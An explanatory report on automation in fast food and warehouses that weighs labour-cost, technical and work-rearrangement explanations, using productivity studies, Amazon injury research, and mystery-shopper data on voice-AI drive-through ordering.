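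Even where labour costs appear to decide what is automated, proponents of the technical view argue that much of the cost of automation comes from technical limits. *Robots Can Do 74% of Physical Tasks* (Choi, 2026), an article for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that Anthropic sorted tasks by setting. Some robots can work only on a line designed for them, others need a reasonably tidy site such as a warehouse, and a few can cope with an unpredictable road. Packing was one of the few jobs in which robots were cost-competitive, and they could do 97 per cent of its tasks. A robot can also weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as a person.

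Choi also reports that a further 20 per cent fall in robot prices would make robots competitive for only 0.8 per cent of working time. A 20 per cent fall in a robot's cost changes the comparison with labour as much as a 25 per cent wage rise. By that arithmetic, even a large wage rise would leave nearly all physical work with people for now. The two views then differ less about present-day wages than about whether more automation depends on cheaper robots or on robots that can work in ordinary surroundings.

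### Robots that learn from pictures, words and movement

Engineers used to program each of a robot's motions, or train the robot from scratch for each task. By 2026, the leading companies working on the hardest handling tasks had switched to robot foundation models, which learn from large amounts of varied data before engineers adapt them to a particular job. The most common type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements.

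Training usually starts with a model that has learned to connect pictures with text, so it can recognise a can or a basket before it has moved one. Engineers add a component that generates movements, then train the whole model on recordings of robots at work. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used about 20,000 hours of such recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Robbyant, the company that developed the model, then trained it on 130 more examples of each test task. If this works well, a warehouse that starts to stock a new product does not need a new program for its robots.

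There is good evidence that general robot models work better than the older specialist ones. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute experiment, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which an adapted general model equalled or outperformed specialist models on nearly all tasks.

Success rates vary with the test. In simulation, *TurboVLA* (2026) achieved 97.6 per cent on LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks, and about 88 per cent on RoboTwin, another set. On four tasks with real robots, *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) averaged 78.8 per cent, against 65.0 per cent for π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. The robots succeeded 88 per cent of the time at moving blocks, but only 70 per cent of the time at unscrewing caps.

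Success rates fall further when tasks are unfamiliar. In simulated kitchens, *World Dreamer v5-lite* succeeded on 80.8 per cent of single tasks of a kind seen in training, 60.0 per cent of familiar tasks with several steps, and 30.6 per cent of unfamiliar tasks with several steps. Rates can be even lower on cheap hardware. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested models on a low-cost arm, and none succeeded in more than two of 20 trials (10 per cent) at sorting objects by colour.

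Some of these robots also fail in ways that would often require an attendant's help. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes models that retry the same action endlessly or make a standard movement unrelated to what is in front of them. The paper's method detects such failures early and with little extra computation, so a robot could at least stop and call for help.

Narrow systems are still far more reliable than general-purpose ones. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse picking above 99 per cent, and possibly at 99.9. A commercial laundry robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99 per cent met the quality standard. Foundation models have greatly widened the range of tasks robots can attempt, but on most of those tasks robots are not yet close to the reliability that the burger example requires. If they reach it, the technical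 argument for human workers will weaken quickly, and in many kinds of workplace at once.

### An order of difficulty

If technical limits decide which tasks are automated, machines should take over information tasks first. An order tapped into a screen is already data, and a misheard spoken order is easy to correct if the customer checks it before cooking starts. Movement through orderly spaces should be automated at about the same time, because a warehouse can have flat floors, fixed routes and labelled crates. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne likewise expected automated workers in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes and offices.

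Picking should be automated next where the employer controls the storage and the robot can leave awkward items to a person. Kitchens should take longer. Rivière and Denain place cooking simple meals at the early research stage, but their standard includes chopping ingredients and learning new recipes, which is more than a burger chain would need. A fryer that receives identical frozen portions is much easier to automate, so single stations should be automated well before whole kitchens.

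If technical limits decide which tasks are automated, wages should affect the timing only for tasks that machines can already do reliably. Warehouses in high-wage and low-wage countries should therefore keep people to handle the same awkward items, even if those in high-wage countries buy transport robots sooner. In delivery, machines should be able to travel along pavements or fly before they can get through buildings. The final few metres to the customer's door should therefore be the last part of the courier's job to be automated.

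## The case that jobs are rearranged rather than removed

The labour-cost and technical explanations both assume that a machine that works well will take paid hours away from people. Managers and labour researchers doubt that this usually happens, and think that firms mainly rearrange the work instead. They disagree about whether the change is good. Managers say it makes the work easier and increases sales, while many labour researchers say it speeds the work up and gets customers to do part of it for free.

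### Shifts that are hard to fill

Managers often say that machines cover work nobody will take. Suppose two people staff a restaurant late at night and one of them quits. The other cannot cook and answer the drive-through speaker at the same time, so the owner must close early or pay somebody overtime. If software answers the speaker, the restaurant can stay open. Nobody is laid off, but the software has still displaced a job if the owner stops advertising the vacancy.

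The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives monthly figures for quits and vacancies. The quit rate is a percentage of all employees, and the vacancy rate is a percentage of all jobs, filled and unfilled. The 2026 figures are preliminary.

| Industry | Quit rate, July 2025 | Quit rate, July 2026 | Vacancy rate, July 2025 | Vacancy rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
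| Hotels and food service | 4.7% | 3.5% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Transport, warehousing and utilities | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| All employers | 2.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% |

Managers are right that restaurants lose staff unusually fast. At the July 2026 rate, hotels and restaurants would have 42 resignations a year for every 100 jobs, compared with about 23 across all employers. The monthly rate was 3.5 per cent again in August, the highest of any US industry, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026).

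However, the argument that machines fill shifts employers cannot staff was much weaker in 2026 than a year earlier. Vacancies in hotels and restaurants had fallen almost to the national average, and layoffs had risen from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent of jobs a month. Some workers may have stayed because they expected trouble finding another job. These figures are averages for a broad industry, so a particular restaurant may still struggle to staff its night shift. Warehouses have less reason to buy machines for this purpose, since workers in their sector quit only slightly more often than average.

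Quitting costs the employer money even when the manager finds a replacement quickly. Someone has to advertise the job, interview applicants and train the new worker, who will be slow for the first few weeks. In an invented example, each replacement takes 60 hours of paid time, worth $1,200 at $20 an hour. A restaurant with 30 employees that loses 3.5 per cent of them each month replaces about 13 people a year. If voice AI cut quitting by a fifth, the owner would replace two or three fewer people and save about $3,000 a year.

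The saving from lower quitting is small compared with the $52,000 a year that 50 hours a week would be worth at the same wage. It would cover a system that costs $30,000 a year only if replacing each worker who quit cost nearly $12,000. Lower quitting is therefore unlikely to be an owner's main reason to buy the machine, especially as higher pay also tends to reduce quitting.

### Taco Bell's claim

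The best-known recent claim of this kind comes from Erika Burkhardt, chief legal officer of Taco Bell's owner, Yum! Brands. She told a conference in October 2026 that AI was "actually increasing retention" in the company's restaurants because it made the work easier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*). Her reasoning is plausible, because a worker taking drive-through orders on a headset has to understand drivers over engine noise, often while taking payment or filling drinks, and gets the complaints when an order is wrong.

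The published evidence is thin. In *Case Study Taco Bell* (2025), Omilia, which supplies the software, wrote that "early indicators" pointed to lower turnover at restaurants with voice AI than at those without it. A year later, when the system was in more than 890 US restaurants, Omilia still called the indicators early and specified that the comparison covered Taco Bell's company-owned restaurants, not franchises. Omilia does not give the turnover rates, the number of restaurants compared or the period.

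Taco Bell also decided which restaurants would get the software, in what Omilia calls a "targeted rollout". If the chain started with its better-run restaurants, those would probably have kept their staff longer anyway. A good test would compare the change in turnover at restaurants that installed the system with the change at similar restaurants still waiting for it. It would also measure how much headset work employees still did, because they stepped in on 30 per cent of Taco Bell orders in the mystery-shopper tests cited in The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*.

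### Selling more to each customer

An owner can profit from an ordering machine that saves no labour if it persuades customers to buy more. A cashier with a long queue may not ask whether the customer wants fries, and some cashiers dislike asking. A kiosk or voice system can suggest an item that goes with the rest of the meal on every order.

A small rise in customer spending can be worth more to a restaurant than the working hours a machine saves. In an invented example, a restaurant sells 300 meals a day at $10 each. If customers start to spend 5 per cent more, its sales rise by about $55,000 a year. If ingredients take a third of that, the owner keeps roughly $36,000, compared with $26,000 from saving 25 hours of work a week at $20 an hour. A chain might therefore want the machine and still keep its crew. Franchisors have a further reason to want it because they earn more when sales rise.

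Estimates of the effect on sales come from companies that sell the software. Omilia claims that its software's suggestions increase the average order by more than 10 per cent. In its Taco Bell case study, however, it says only that the rollout is meant to keep total sales and transactions "on par or better" than at other restaurants. A vendor would probably not describe sales as on par if orders had grown by 10 per cent across the chain and customers had come as often as before. The higher figure may come from the best restaurants, or from a subset of orders. Software probably makes suggestions more consistently than a tired cashier, but it is much less certain how often customers accept them, or whether some are annoyed enough to go elsewhere.

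### The rise in restaurant productivity

US restaurants have recently become much more productive, and the most detailed study of the increase attributes it mainly to a change in how customers buy food. *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues, 2025) measures productivity as inflation-adjusted sales per employee. Across US restaurants and bars, productivity was roughly flat from 1992 to 2019. It fell by more than 20 per cent at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, then rose to about 15 per cent above its pre-pandemic level and stayed there.

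Restaurant sales had grown by about 20 per cent from their 2015–19 average, but employment had grown by only 5 per cent. At the old level of productivity, restaurants would have needed about 14 per cent more staff than they had, so they avoided a large amount of hiring. Longer shifts do not explain this, because the average working week was slightly shorter than before the pandemic.

To look for the cause, Goolsbee and colleagues combined phone-location records with card payments for more than 100,000 limited-service restaurants from 2019 to 2022. The records do not identify employees, so the researchers counted every visit longer than four hours as a shift. They found that the average restaurant had not grown, which ruled out economies of scale. Customer visits per employee had also risen, so higher prices could not fully explain the increase.

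What had changed was how long customers stayed. Visits of ten minutes or less rose from about half of the total to more than 60 per cent. Goolsbee and colleagues then followed each restaurant over time, removing any change that affected all restaurants in the same month. Productivity rose most where short visits increased most. To see how much of the overall rise this could explain, they multiplied the estimated effect of each length of visit by the change in its share of all visits between 2019 and April 2022:

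(4.280 × 0.081) − (3.661 × 0.023) − (3.339 × 0.045) ≈ 0.11

The terms stand for visits of up to 10 minutes, 11 to 20 minutes, and 21 to 60 minutes, each compared with visits of one to four hours. Together they imply a productivity increase of about 11 per cent, which is most of the industry's 15 per cent rise. The same calculation gives 22 per cent for McDonald's but only 4 per cent for Domino's, which already relied on takeaway and delivery.

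Goolsbee and colleagues conclude that takeaway and delivery caused most of the growth in short visits. A customer who collects a bag does not need a table or leave a tray to clear, so the same crew can serve more people without new kitchen equipment. They reason that faster service should have cut some visits of 11 to 20 minutes to under ten, but the share of visits in that range did not fall when the shortest visits first jumped. By April 2022 that share had fallen by 2.3 percentage points, so faster service may have contributed later.

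The study cannot rule out that technology contributed, because it has no data on equipment or on how each customer ordered. Many takeaway customers order through an app, which saves a cashier's time just as a kiosk does. The link between short visits and productivity is also a correlation, and a restaurant that became better organised might then have attracted more takeaway customers. Even so, the rise is large enough that it is unsafe to assume machines explain every gain in meals served per worker.

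### Work that customers do for nothing

Some of the work moved out of the restaurant. Goolsbee and colleagues point out that people who eat at home clean up after themselves, and that a delivery service makes a journey the customer would otherwise have made. They expect the shift in cleaning to be smaller in fast food than in restaurants with waiters and dishwashers. But sales per employee does not count the time of customers, or of couriers who are not on the restaurant's payroll, so this measure of productivity can rise when work only moves to them.

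A kiosk has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a restaurant with 300 orders a day, a cashier spends a minute on each order, or five hours in all, and customers spend the same five hours ordering. If each customer needs two minutes to order at a kiosk, the cashier's five hours disappear but customers spend ten hours ordering instead of five, so the total human time is unchanged. If the manager cuts the crew's hours from 60 to 55, measured productivity rises by 9 per cent.

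Customers may not mind self-service, since several can order at once, which shortens the queue, and some prefer to read the menu without a cashier waiting. Labour researchers still describe it as unpaid work, and the crew loses the five hours just as it would if a robot had taken over the task. "Rearranged" is too mild a word for this unless the manager gives the crew other work to fill the time. Firms also move work to people whom customers never see, such as remote staff who help voice AI with difficult orders or supervise delivery robots.

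### Faster work and different injuries

Labour researchers have made this case in most detail for warehouses. In *The Future of Warehouse Work*, a 2019 study for the UC Berkeley Labor Center, Gutelius and Theodore did not expect dramatic job losses over the following decade. They thought machines would relieve workers of some heavy lifting, but that employers would also use technology to raise the pace, monitor people more closely and simplify tasks so that new workers needed less training. Warehouse employment has since grown, though online shopping would have increased it even if they were wrong about the machines.

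Managers were more optimistic. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, told Fortune (2019) that robots would "extend human capability" by shifting people to tasks that require problem-solving and common sense. If he was right, jobs in robotic warehouses should have become more varied.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared injuries at robotic and conventional Amazon warehouses. The data covered more than 140 US sites between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The study used a triple-difference method, which compares changes between groups and then checks how the difference in those changes varies with a further condition. This removes the effect of many lasting differences between sites, such as a building's age, that would distort a simple comparison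 of injury rates.

Robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, meaning those that kept a worker off the job, such as broken bones. But they had 77 per cent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, after which the worker often moved to lighter duties. This increase was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

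Whether robots reduced the total number of injuries depends on how common each kind was to begin with. With these percentages, a conventional warehouse with ten severe injuries and two minor ones would go from 12 injuries to between nine and ten, while one with ten of each would go from 20 to about 24. The total rises whenever minor injuries start at more than about half the number of severe ones. Even then, many people would accept several more minor injuries to prevent one severe one.

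Burtch and colleagues suggest that minor injuries increased because workers make fewer kinds of movement once robots take over the walking and heavy lifting, and because they repeat those movements faster. To check, they analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as at conventional sites. Some said they were burnt out, and others said they "zone out". These accounts are hard to reconcile with Brady's picture of people freed for problem-solving. Workers who post online may not be typical, but the timing of the injuries also fits the explanation, since they increased most when the warehouses were busiest.

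The availability of light duties may also explain part of the pattern. An injury counts as severe if the injured person stays off work, and employers can influence that by offering light duties. If robotic sites had more light work to offer, the same sprain could count as severe in a conventional warehouse but non-severe in a robotic one.

The definition also helps explain why earlier counts appear to contradict the study. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) describes an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which used internal records from more than 150 sites. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, cites a union-backed report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54 per cent more than at the others. Both investigations counted injuries that led to light duties as serious, so their totals combined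 a type of injury that Burtch and colleagues found to be falling with one they found to be rising. They also didn't separate the effect of robots from other differences between the sites.

Amazon disputed Reveal's use of the word "serious" and said that the time off it gives people to recover had inflated the figures. It also says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and lost-time injuries than its other sites. The lower lost-time rate agrees with Burtch and colleagues. The lower overall rate is harder to reconcile with a 77 per cent rise in minor injuries, unless severe injuries were much more common than minor ones or conditions had improved since 2020. Amazon's comparison does not adjust for differences between sites either.

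Amazon says it automates the hardest physical work first. *Meet the growing army of Amazon robots working alongside humans* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes the company's head of robotics, Joseph Quinlivan, as saying robots take on the "most challenging tasks", such as lifting. A US Senate investigation in 2024 found that the injury rate at Amazon was nearly twice the industry average, a finding the company rejected.

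Surveys add some evidence on pain that injury logs may miss. Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for *Pain Points*. They found that 41 per cent reported an injury on the job and 69 per cent had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. These answers suggest that the pace is hard on many workers, but they do not isolate the effect of robots.

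### Dull, dirty and dangerous

Robot makers usually answer worries about jobs by saying that robots do "dull, dirty and dangerous" work that people would rather avoid. Occupational Health & Safety (2026), a trade magazine, similarly argues that warehouses need new technology, citing 5.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, against 2.7 across private industry. The rate in food service is 2.4, a little below that average, so danger is a much better argument for a robot that lifts boxes than for a kiosk.

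*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) examines how robotics researchers use the phrase in its title. It covers 919 publications from 1980 to 2024 that contained the phrase. Only 25 defined any of the three words, and only 80 named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Others gave tasks as broad as "home care", so a reader has to guess which part is dull, dirty or dangerous. Most of these papers, then, use the phrase to justify building robots without checking it against an actual job.

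Nakajima and colleagues want engineers to consult workers, partly because official records are incomplete. Some studies estimate that up to 70 per cent of injuries are missing from administrative databases. Workers may be afraid to report an injury or unable to afford time off, and many systems count only injuries that lead to absence. Those systems would have recorded the 40 per cent fall in severe injuries at Amazon's robotic sites but missed the 77 per cent rise in less severe ones. The workers' posts also suggest that robots made the job duller even as they made severe injuries less common.

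The phrase does not describe fast food well either. Cleaning a grease trap is dull and dirty and can be dangerous, yet chains have put far more effort into automating order-taking, which is at worst dull. Cost, technical difficulty and the chance to sell more explain that choice better than a wish to spare the crew unpleasant work.

### What should happen to pace and headcount

If firms mainly rearrange the work, a restaurant that installs kiosks or voice AI should have nearly as many employees a year later as it had before, but they should spend less of each shift at the till and more of it bagging, cleaning and bringing out food. In warehouses, the number of items each person picks should rise much more than the workforce shrinks. Managers would expect workers at automated sites to quit less and have fewer injuries overall. Labour researchers would expect more strain injuries and higher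 targets, and little drop in quitting unless the employer also raises pay or slows the pace.

A stable headcount would not confirm either version, since the employer might otherwise have hired more people, or might not be using the machine. A researcher would have to know what happened to the hours the machine freed. On the rearrangement view, most of those hours go into other work in the same building, or into better service that the owner would not otherwise have paid for.

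## Can machines take the order?

Fast-food chains have automated order-taking further than any other part of the crew's work. They were using kiosks and phone apps years before voice AI could handle drive-through orders.

### Kiosks and phone apps

At a kiosk, customers can pick only from valid options, so the software never has to interpret what they meant. They can still tap the wrong burger, but they see the whole order before they pay. An app takes orders the same way before the customer arrives. It also stores their card and their usual order, and at the drive-through they only have to give a code.

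With kiosks and apps, the crew doesn't have to enter the order or take payment. Voice AI usually only enters the order, so drive-through customers still pay a worker at the window.

The crew still has to serve customers who pay cash, want a refund or cannot find the button for extra sauce. The kitchen also has to time app orders so that customers do not wait and the fries stay hot. For Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), mystery shoppers visited 13 US chains. The average queue had fallen from 2.76 cars in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025, but the average visit had shortened only from 6 minutes 13 seconds to 5 minutes 35 seconds. Intouch Insight attributes this to each car bringing a more complicated order, often one placed or paid for by phone.

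Chains rarely report kiosk sales separately. They usually report a "digital" share that combines kiosks, apps, websites and delivery platforms. By 2025, Yum! Brands, which owns Taco Bell and KFC, was reporting that more than half of its restaurants' sales worldwide were digital. For the fast-food industry as a whole, Intouch Insight (2025) cited a projection of "up to 70%" by the end of that year, which is a forecast of a maximum rather than a measurement. McDonald's has nearly 220 million loyalty members who have been active in the past 90 days, according to its announcement *McDonald’s Advances NEXT Strategy To Become First Choice for More Customers* (2026), but a member who scans a code at the counter for points may still order from a cashier.

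McDonald's explained the economics of kiosks to its US franchisees in 2016. Installing them cost $50,000 to $60,000 a restaurant, according to Fortune (2016), and the company offered to help pay. At $10 an hour, $55,000 would have paid for three hours of work a day for five years. Yet Steve Easterbrook, then chief executive, did not expect restaurants to employ fewer people, because order-takers would carry food to tables and help customers learn to use the kiosks.

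The company's main argument to franchisees was that sales would rise. A British executive said in a video that the changes had raised sales in central London by 8 per cent. In the earlier example of a restaurant that sells 300 meals a day at $10, the same increase would bring in about $88,000 more a year, or $58,000 after ingredients, enough to pay for the kiosks in a year without cutting any shifts. However, the 8 per cent is the company's own figure for one busy district, and the changes included table service as well as kiosks.

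Ten years later, results are still uneven. Gritton (2026), in *QSRs move beyond tech testing to launch*, reports on a survey of 147 executives at US fast-food companies with at least 200 locations. The survey concluded that only about half of operators get meaningful benefits from even the most common digital technologies. Two equipment makers helped produce the survey, and they gain if chains decide they need better-connected systems.

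### How voice AI takes an order

At a drive-through, the microphone picks up the driver's voice along with the engine, the wind, the radio and any children in the back seat. The software filters out what noise it can and turns the rest into words. It also has to detect when the driver has finished. If it responds too soon, it interrupts someone who has paused to read the menu, and if it waits too long, the driver assumes the order wasn't heard and starts again. The software can use the menu to interpret unclear words, since a customer at a burger chain is more likely to say "bacon" than "beacon". Some systems can also handle a change of language, such as the one at Checkers and Rally's, which can switch between English and Spanish within an order, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

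Next, the software has to match the words to items on the menu. A driver who asks for "two number fours, one with no onions, actually make that both" has given an item, a quantity, a change and a correction to the change. Even with a perfect transcript, the software has to work out what "that" refers to. One of Intouch Insight's shoppers asked for chili instead of fries with a combo meal. The AI apparently kept the fries as the default side and added the chili, so the shopper paid for both. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes a similar problem that Alex Susskind, who studies restaurant operations at Cornell University, had when ordering by phone. He wanted one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese, but the software kept treating the order as two pizzas however often he corrected it.

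The software can then read the order back or show it on a screen. If it gets each of an order's six details right 98 per cent of the time, it gets the whole order right only about 89 per cent of the time. If drivers then correct half of the faulty orders, the figure rises to about 94 per cent. Confirmation is therefore a cheap way to improve accuracy, but many drive-throughs lack a screen for it. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), which covered both AI and ordinary sites, only 44.4 per cent of visits had a screen that displayed the order.

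Once the driver agrees, the software enters the order into the till, which prices it and sends it to the kitchen. This step needs checks that a cashier makes without thinking. Taco Bell's system accepted an order for 18,000 cups of water, according to McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025). The software may have heard every word correctly. A limit on quantities would have stopped the order, and adding one is much easier than improving speech recognition.

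If the software gets stuck, it passes the driver to an employee. In Intouch Insight's 2025 tests, the most common reasons were that the AI could not handle a special request, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out. The employee hears the driver through a headset and has to take over the order partway through, usually while doing something else. A restaurant that expects a few such calls an hour has to keep an employee available to take them.

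### What mystery shoppers found

Intouch Insight's shoppers provide the best independent evidence on how well voice AI takes orders. In June and July 2026 they made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were reported to use it. They filled in the same questionnaire as the shoppers in the main study, which covered 13 chains with 165 visits each. Intouch Insight had also carried out 120 visits to AI sites in 2025.

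| | AI sites, 2025 | All 13 chains, 2025 | AI sites, 2026 | All 13 chains, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order correct | 82.5% | 87% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Shopper offered an extra or larger item | 71% | 58% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Shopper satisfied overall | 97% | 91% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Accuracy at AI sites probably improved. The restaurants got 109 of 120 orders right (90.8 per cent), compared with 99 of 120 (82.5 per cent) the year before. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 17 if nothing had changed. Their lead of one and a half points over the 13 chains in 2026 is far too small to be meaningful with 120 visits. "Order correct" describes what the shopper found in the bag, so it includes the kitchen's mistakes and misses any misheard item that a worker corrected.

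Voice AI did not make visits quicker. They averaged 5 minutes 14 seconds at AI sites and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same three chains in the main study. In 2025, Intouch Insight had found service about 20 seconds faster at AI sites, but it compared them with the average for all 13 chains, so the gap may have reflected which chains had the software. If cooking and packing hold up the queue, equal times would be expected, because taking an order faster only moves the wait to the window.

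Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order in 2026, down from 34 per cent in 2025, when the average across all chains was 22 per cent. In the 2025 study, visits in which customers had to repeat themselves took 1 minute 25 seconds longer on average. In 2026, 63 per cent of shoppers found the AI easy to deal with and 21.7 per cent found it difficult.

The widest gap between software and staff was in upselling. Shoppers at AI sites heard a suggestion to buy more on 79.2 per cent of visits, about 20 percentage points more than at the same chains in the main study. How often customers accept these suggestions is still unknown.

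Results also vary between chains. In an earlier round of tests, Intouch Insight found that one chain's accuracy was 11 percentage points below the benchmark. Another chain had chosen an artificial-sounding voice so that customers would know they were talking to a machine. Two-thirds of its shoppers called the experience easy and smooth, the highest share of any chain, although they rated its tone far below that of the friendliest system.

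### How many orders the software finishes

At the 120 sites visited in 2026, the AI took some or all of the order on 92 visits and completed 77 orders from start to finish. That is 84 per cent of the orders it took part in, but only 64 per cent of all visits. On the other 28 visits, the AI took none of the order, even though the restaurant was supposed to be using it. The system may have been down, or a manager may have switched it off for the rush. Counting the restaurants with voice AI therefore overstates how many orders it handles.

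In 2025 the AI took the whole order on 72 per cent of visits, handed over to an employee on 21 per cent and only greeted the customer on the remaining 7 per cent. Excluding the greeting-only visits, it finished 77 per cent of the orders it began, so the rise to 84 per cent in 2026 is a real but modest improvement if the two counts are comparable. Other tests in 2025 found a similar intervention rate. In one cited by The Next Web, employees stepped in on 22 per cent of 120 visits to Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's.

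Employees were also more accurate. In 2025, 81 per cent of the orders that the AI took alone were right, compared with 95 per cent of those it passed to an employee. The second figure comes from only about 25 visits. Still, employees were getting the harder orders, and 62 per cent of the incorrect AI orders got a special request wrong.

The trade publication PYMNTS, citing QSR Magazine's 2026 drive-through report, gives a much lower completion rate. It writes that AI completed 40 per cent of orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's without employee intervention, double the previous year's rate. Intouch Insight's counts do not give that figure, whether the 77 completed orders are divided by 92 or by 120. Doubling to 40 per cent also implies a rate of 20 per cent in 2025, when Intouch Insight's figure was 72. Either somebody has made a mistake or the two figures measure different things.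 Intouch Insight advertises a comparison of "Automation vs. true AI ordering" in its *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), so the 40 per cent may come from a stricter definition of an AI order, which might exclude orders in which an employee said anything to the driver before the window. The visit counts are the safer guide, because it is clear what they include.

The completion rate greatly affects staffing. If taking drive-through orders fills 50 hours a week at a restaurant, the crew would still spend about eight hours on it at a completion rate of 84 per cent, 18 hours at 64 per cent and 30 hours at 40 per cent.

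### People behind the voice

Some vendors of automated drive-through ordering have had remote workers listen to the conversation and type or correct the order while the software does the talking. The best-documented case is Presto Automation, whose customers included Checkers and Carl's Jr. Presto disclosed in 2023 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that off-site staff in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 per cent of orders. The Commission concluded in January 2025 that the company had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders had needed a person.

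Using remote workers to correct the software can make sense. Each correction gives the software an example of the right response, so a vendor may pay for many corrections at first and far fewer later. Unlike a cashier at a single site, one remote worker can also cover several restaurants, taking orders from one while another is quiet. But the vendor has to cover these workers' wages in its price, so the restaurant's saving depends on the difference in pay between remote workers and cashiers as well as on the software.

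Mystery shoppers cannot detect this kind of help. They would record an order as completed by AI even if someone thousands of miles away had typed it, so the 77 completed orders are an upper limit on what the software did alone. Presto's practices do not show that the vendors at Burger King, Taco Bell or Wendy's work the same way in 2026. A chain could settle the question by publishing separate rates for how often its crew and the vendor's staff intervene.

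### McDonald's tries twice

McDonald's first tested voice ordering with IBM in more than 100 US restaurants. It ended the test in 2024, after customers' videos of botched orders spread online, according to Sataua.

In June 2026 McDonald's announced a second attempt at automated order-taking, this time with Google. The Washington Times (2026) reported that five US restaurants were testing the voice assistant, called Archy, which is part of a larger system, ArchIQ, that also manages stock and schedules. The trade magazine Restaurant Business advised the chain to "tread carefully". Good Morning America reported that most reactions on social media were hostile, and that many people said they would rather talk to a human. McDonald's said the system was not meant to replace jobs, and had not yet confirmed any plan to extend it.

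By late September it had one, and the US rollout is due to start in 2027. Archy now takes orders in English and Spanish, and McDonald's claims that it is more than 90 per cent accurate. What that means depends on whether the company counts orders or items. If nine in ten complete orders are right, a restaurant with 3,000 drive-through orders a week would have up to 300 faulty ones for the crew to catch. If nine in ten individual items are right, an order of four items would be entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time. McDonald's crews got orders right on 86 per cent of Intouch Insight's visits in 2025, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Archy's because it includes mistakes in packing the bag. McDonald's is addressing packing mistakes separately, with scales that weigh the bag. The scales are in 10,000 restaurants, and the company plans to have them in 20,000 by 2028,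 according to Durbin.

Ian Borden, the finance chief, has said that the 50 hours a week Archy could free are not meant to reduce staffing, which closely matches what Easterbrook said about kiosks ten years earlier. The company has also promised investors an efficiency gain of about 2.5 percentage points in its restaurants, though from the whole programme and not from voice ordering alone. If franchisees keep paying for every hour that Archy frees, all of that gain will have to come from elsewhere, such as higher sales, less waste or fewer remade meals. Whatever Borden intends, it will largely be up to franchisees whether to keep paying for those hours.

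Jonathan Maze, who edits Restaurant Business, told Good Morning America that one could imagine McDonald's having no human order-takers within five or ten years. That is plausible for customers who can use a kiosk, an app or a working voice system, but it would not necessarily mean smaller crews.

### Taco Bell, Checkers and Chick-fil-A

Taco Bell began introducing voice AI in 2023 and had it in more than 500 drive-throughs when videos of its mistakes, including the order for 18,000 cups of water, became popular in 2025. The chain reconsidered how it used the software but kept expanding it. By July 2026, it had voice AI from Omilia in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states, a little over a tenth of its US restaurants, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). PYMNTS gave the same figure in October, so growth over the summer may have been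 slow. Taco Bell would probably have cut back by then if the trial had failed, and Omilia's claim that workers quit less gives the chain another reason to continue.

Checkers and Rally's is a much smaller chain, but uses voice AI heavily. Its system had taken more than 11 million orders in 2026 by early December, and the chain plans to have it in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. Crew interventions have halved since January, but if they fell from 30 to 15 per cent of orders, for example, the crew would still be interrupted often. The measure also leaves out help from any remote staff, which matters given the disclosures by Presto, the chain's former supplier.

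Wendy's has used its own system, FreshAI, since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). But only 6 per cent of US restaurants were using AI for customer orders in early 2026, according to Restaurant Dive.

Chick-fil-A's chief executive, Andrew Cathy, said the chain would use AI behind the scenes but would not replace the people who take drive-through orders, because their hospitality was too important. Many of them stand outside with tablets, taking orders along the queue and directing cars. Susskind thinks this contact makes the wait easier to bear.

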